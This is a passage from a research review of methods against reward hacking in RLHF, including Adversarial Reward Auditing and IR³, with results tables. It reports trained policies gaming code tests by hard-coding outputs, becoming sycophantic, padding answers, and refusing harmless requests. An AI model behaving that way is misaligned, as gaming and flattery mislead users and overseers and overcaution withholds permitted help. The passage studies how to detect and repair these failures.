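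In the second stage, PPO trains a new policy on the reward $R \times A^\gamma$, with $\gamma$ set to 2 or 3. In a test on high-scoring answers, the Auditor gave an average probability of 0.89 to genuine answers and 0.21 to exploits. At $\gamma = 2$, an answer with a probability of 0.89 would keep 79% of its reward, and one with 0.21 would keep 4%. The multiplication works only for positive rewards, because shrinking an exploit's negative reward towards zero would raise it.

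The results for Llama-3.1-8B were typical of the three models tested. Code gaming means passing tests by tricks such as hard-coding the expected output. The helpfulness scores come from the sycophancy experiment.

| Training | Sycophancy | Average length, tokens | Code gaming | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 44.8 |
| PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 79.2 |
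| PPO with a reward-model ensemble | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% | 66.9 |
| PPO after retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 70.4 |
| PPO with the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 78.6 |

The ensemble removed about half of the sycophancy that PPO had added, but it lowered helpfulness by 12 points. The Auditor removed nearly all of the added sycophancy and kept the helpfulness. It also did better than retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers, so the Auditor's training examples alone don't explain the improvement.

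The sycophancy result is surprising because annotators tend to favour agreement, so a method that used only their choices should inherit that preference. The check on the genuine examples may explain the result, since a correctness measure contains information that the comparisons lack. The researchers varied how they selected the Hacker's exploits but didn't isolate the effect of this check in their ablations.

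An Auditor also works best on the kinds of exploit it was trained on. The researchers scored how well it ranked genuine answers above exploits, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.75 to 0.77 when trained on sycophancy and tested on length, or the reverse, but only 0.55 to 0.62 when trained on either of these and tested on code gaming, or the reverse.

### Finding the features behind the hacking

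A developer may discover reward hacking only after training has finished. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to repair the finished policy by inferring what reward it learned to pursue, even if the original reward model is unavailable.

Their method uses the same fact as DPO, that the optimal policy is the reference policy reweighted by reward. For each prompt, they mix one answer from the trained policy with four from the starting model, and train a new network $R$ to identify the trained policy's answer. With $\beta$ absorbed into $R$, the probability that it is answer $i$ is

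$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{4} e^{R(x,y_j)}}.$$

The starting model's probabilities and the constant $Z(x)$ multiply every term equally, so they cancel. In tests with five known reward models, the reconstructed scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the originals.

A second network, a sparse autoencoder, then splits each reconstructed score into a sum of contributions from a few active features. The researchers collect known hacked answers and flag any feature that raises those answers' scores and contributes at least two standard deviations more than usual. For length bias, they found 22 such features, including ones for restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists.

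The simplest repair is to train the policy only on the reward from unflagged features. A stronger repair also subtracts the flagged features' points as a penalty. Suppose a padded answer gets 1.5 points from unflagged features and 2.0 from flagged ones, while a concise answer gets 2.0 and 0.2. The padded answer wins under the original reward, 3.5 to 2.2. Leaving out the flagged points puts the concise answer ahead, 2.0 to 1.5, and subtracting them as a penalty widens its lead, 1.8 to −0.5.

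In the researchers' experiments, subtraction raised gold reward from 3.52 to 4.38 and reduced the gap between proxy and gold reward from 1.86 to 0.41. In a separate test of excessive caution, the policy's refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, and it still refused 91.2% of harmful ones. With the strongest competing method, which filters irrelevant information out of the reward model, gold reward reached 3.95 and the policy refused 14.5% of harmless requests. The researchers didn't test ensembles or the Auditor, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these defences is best.

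IR³ needs about 100 to 500 examples of reward hacking, and whoever collects them has to know what the hacking looks like. At four minutes per example and $111 an hour, 500 examples would cost $3,700. The cost is small, but the examples are effectively new human labels.

### Computing, data and judges

| Method | Extra computing | Labelled data it assumes | Who or what judged the results |
|---|---|---|---|
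| Ensemble with shared pretraining | Several reward models to train and run | The original comparisons | Gold models and PaLM 2 |
| Ensemble with separate pretraining | The same, plus several pretraining runs | The original comparisons | A larger reward model and PaLM 2 |
| Three heads on one model | Little more than one reward model | The original comparisons | A gold model |
| Weight averaging (WARM) | Several training runs, no extra scoring | The original comparisons | A gold model, in Fu and Xue's test |
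| UMM-RM | Twice the training time, no extra scoring | The original comparisons | A gold model and GPT-4.1 nano |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | A Hacker and an Auditor to train; about 72 hours on eight GPUs | Comparisons, plus a correctness check on good answers | Benchmarks, GPT-4 and GPT-4o |
| IR³ | 20–50 GPU-hours for a PPO repair of a 7-billion-parameter model, 5–10 for a simpler one | 100–500 known hacked answers | Gold reward, refusal tests and GPT-4 |

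None of the main results in these studies relies on human ratings of the finished policies. Researchers can still measure sycophancy and code gaming by checking whether a model kept a correct answer or solved the problem. The lack of human ratings matters more for general quality, because an AI judge may give high scores to lists and a confident tone, as the reward model does.

### Preferences the comparisons never contained

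The annotators in the earlier example compared only answers of 50 to 150 words. People might stop preferring longer answers at 200 words, or they might go on preferring them. Preferences up to 150 words would be the same in both cases, and so would the comparisons. Any method that uses only those comparisons will therefore train the same reward model in both cases, and that model can't be right about 300-word answers in both. Keeping answers short is safer, but it gives up a real improvement if people do go on preferring longer ones.

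Ten newly labeled comparisons would usually be enough to tell the two worlds apart, and would cost about $13 in annotators' pay at the general rate. Under the gold rewards from the earlier example, annotators in the first world would choose a 300-word answer over a 200-word one 27% of the time. If each extra hundred words added 2 points in the second world, they would choose the longer answer 88% of the time.

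It is hard to know which ten pairs to pay annotators to label. Choosing pairs on which the reward models' predictions differ wouldn't help here, because all five straight-line models predict that the 300-word answer wins 86% to 90% of the time. A developer is more likely to find the problem by reading the policy's latest answers, noticing that they have grown longer, and asking annotators about the extra length.
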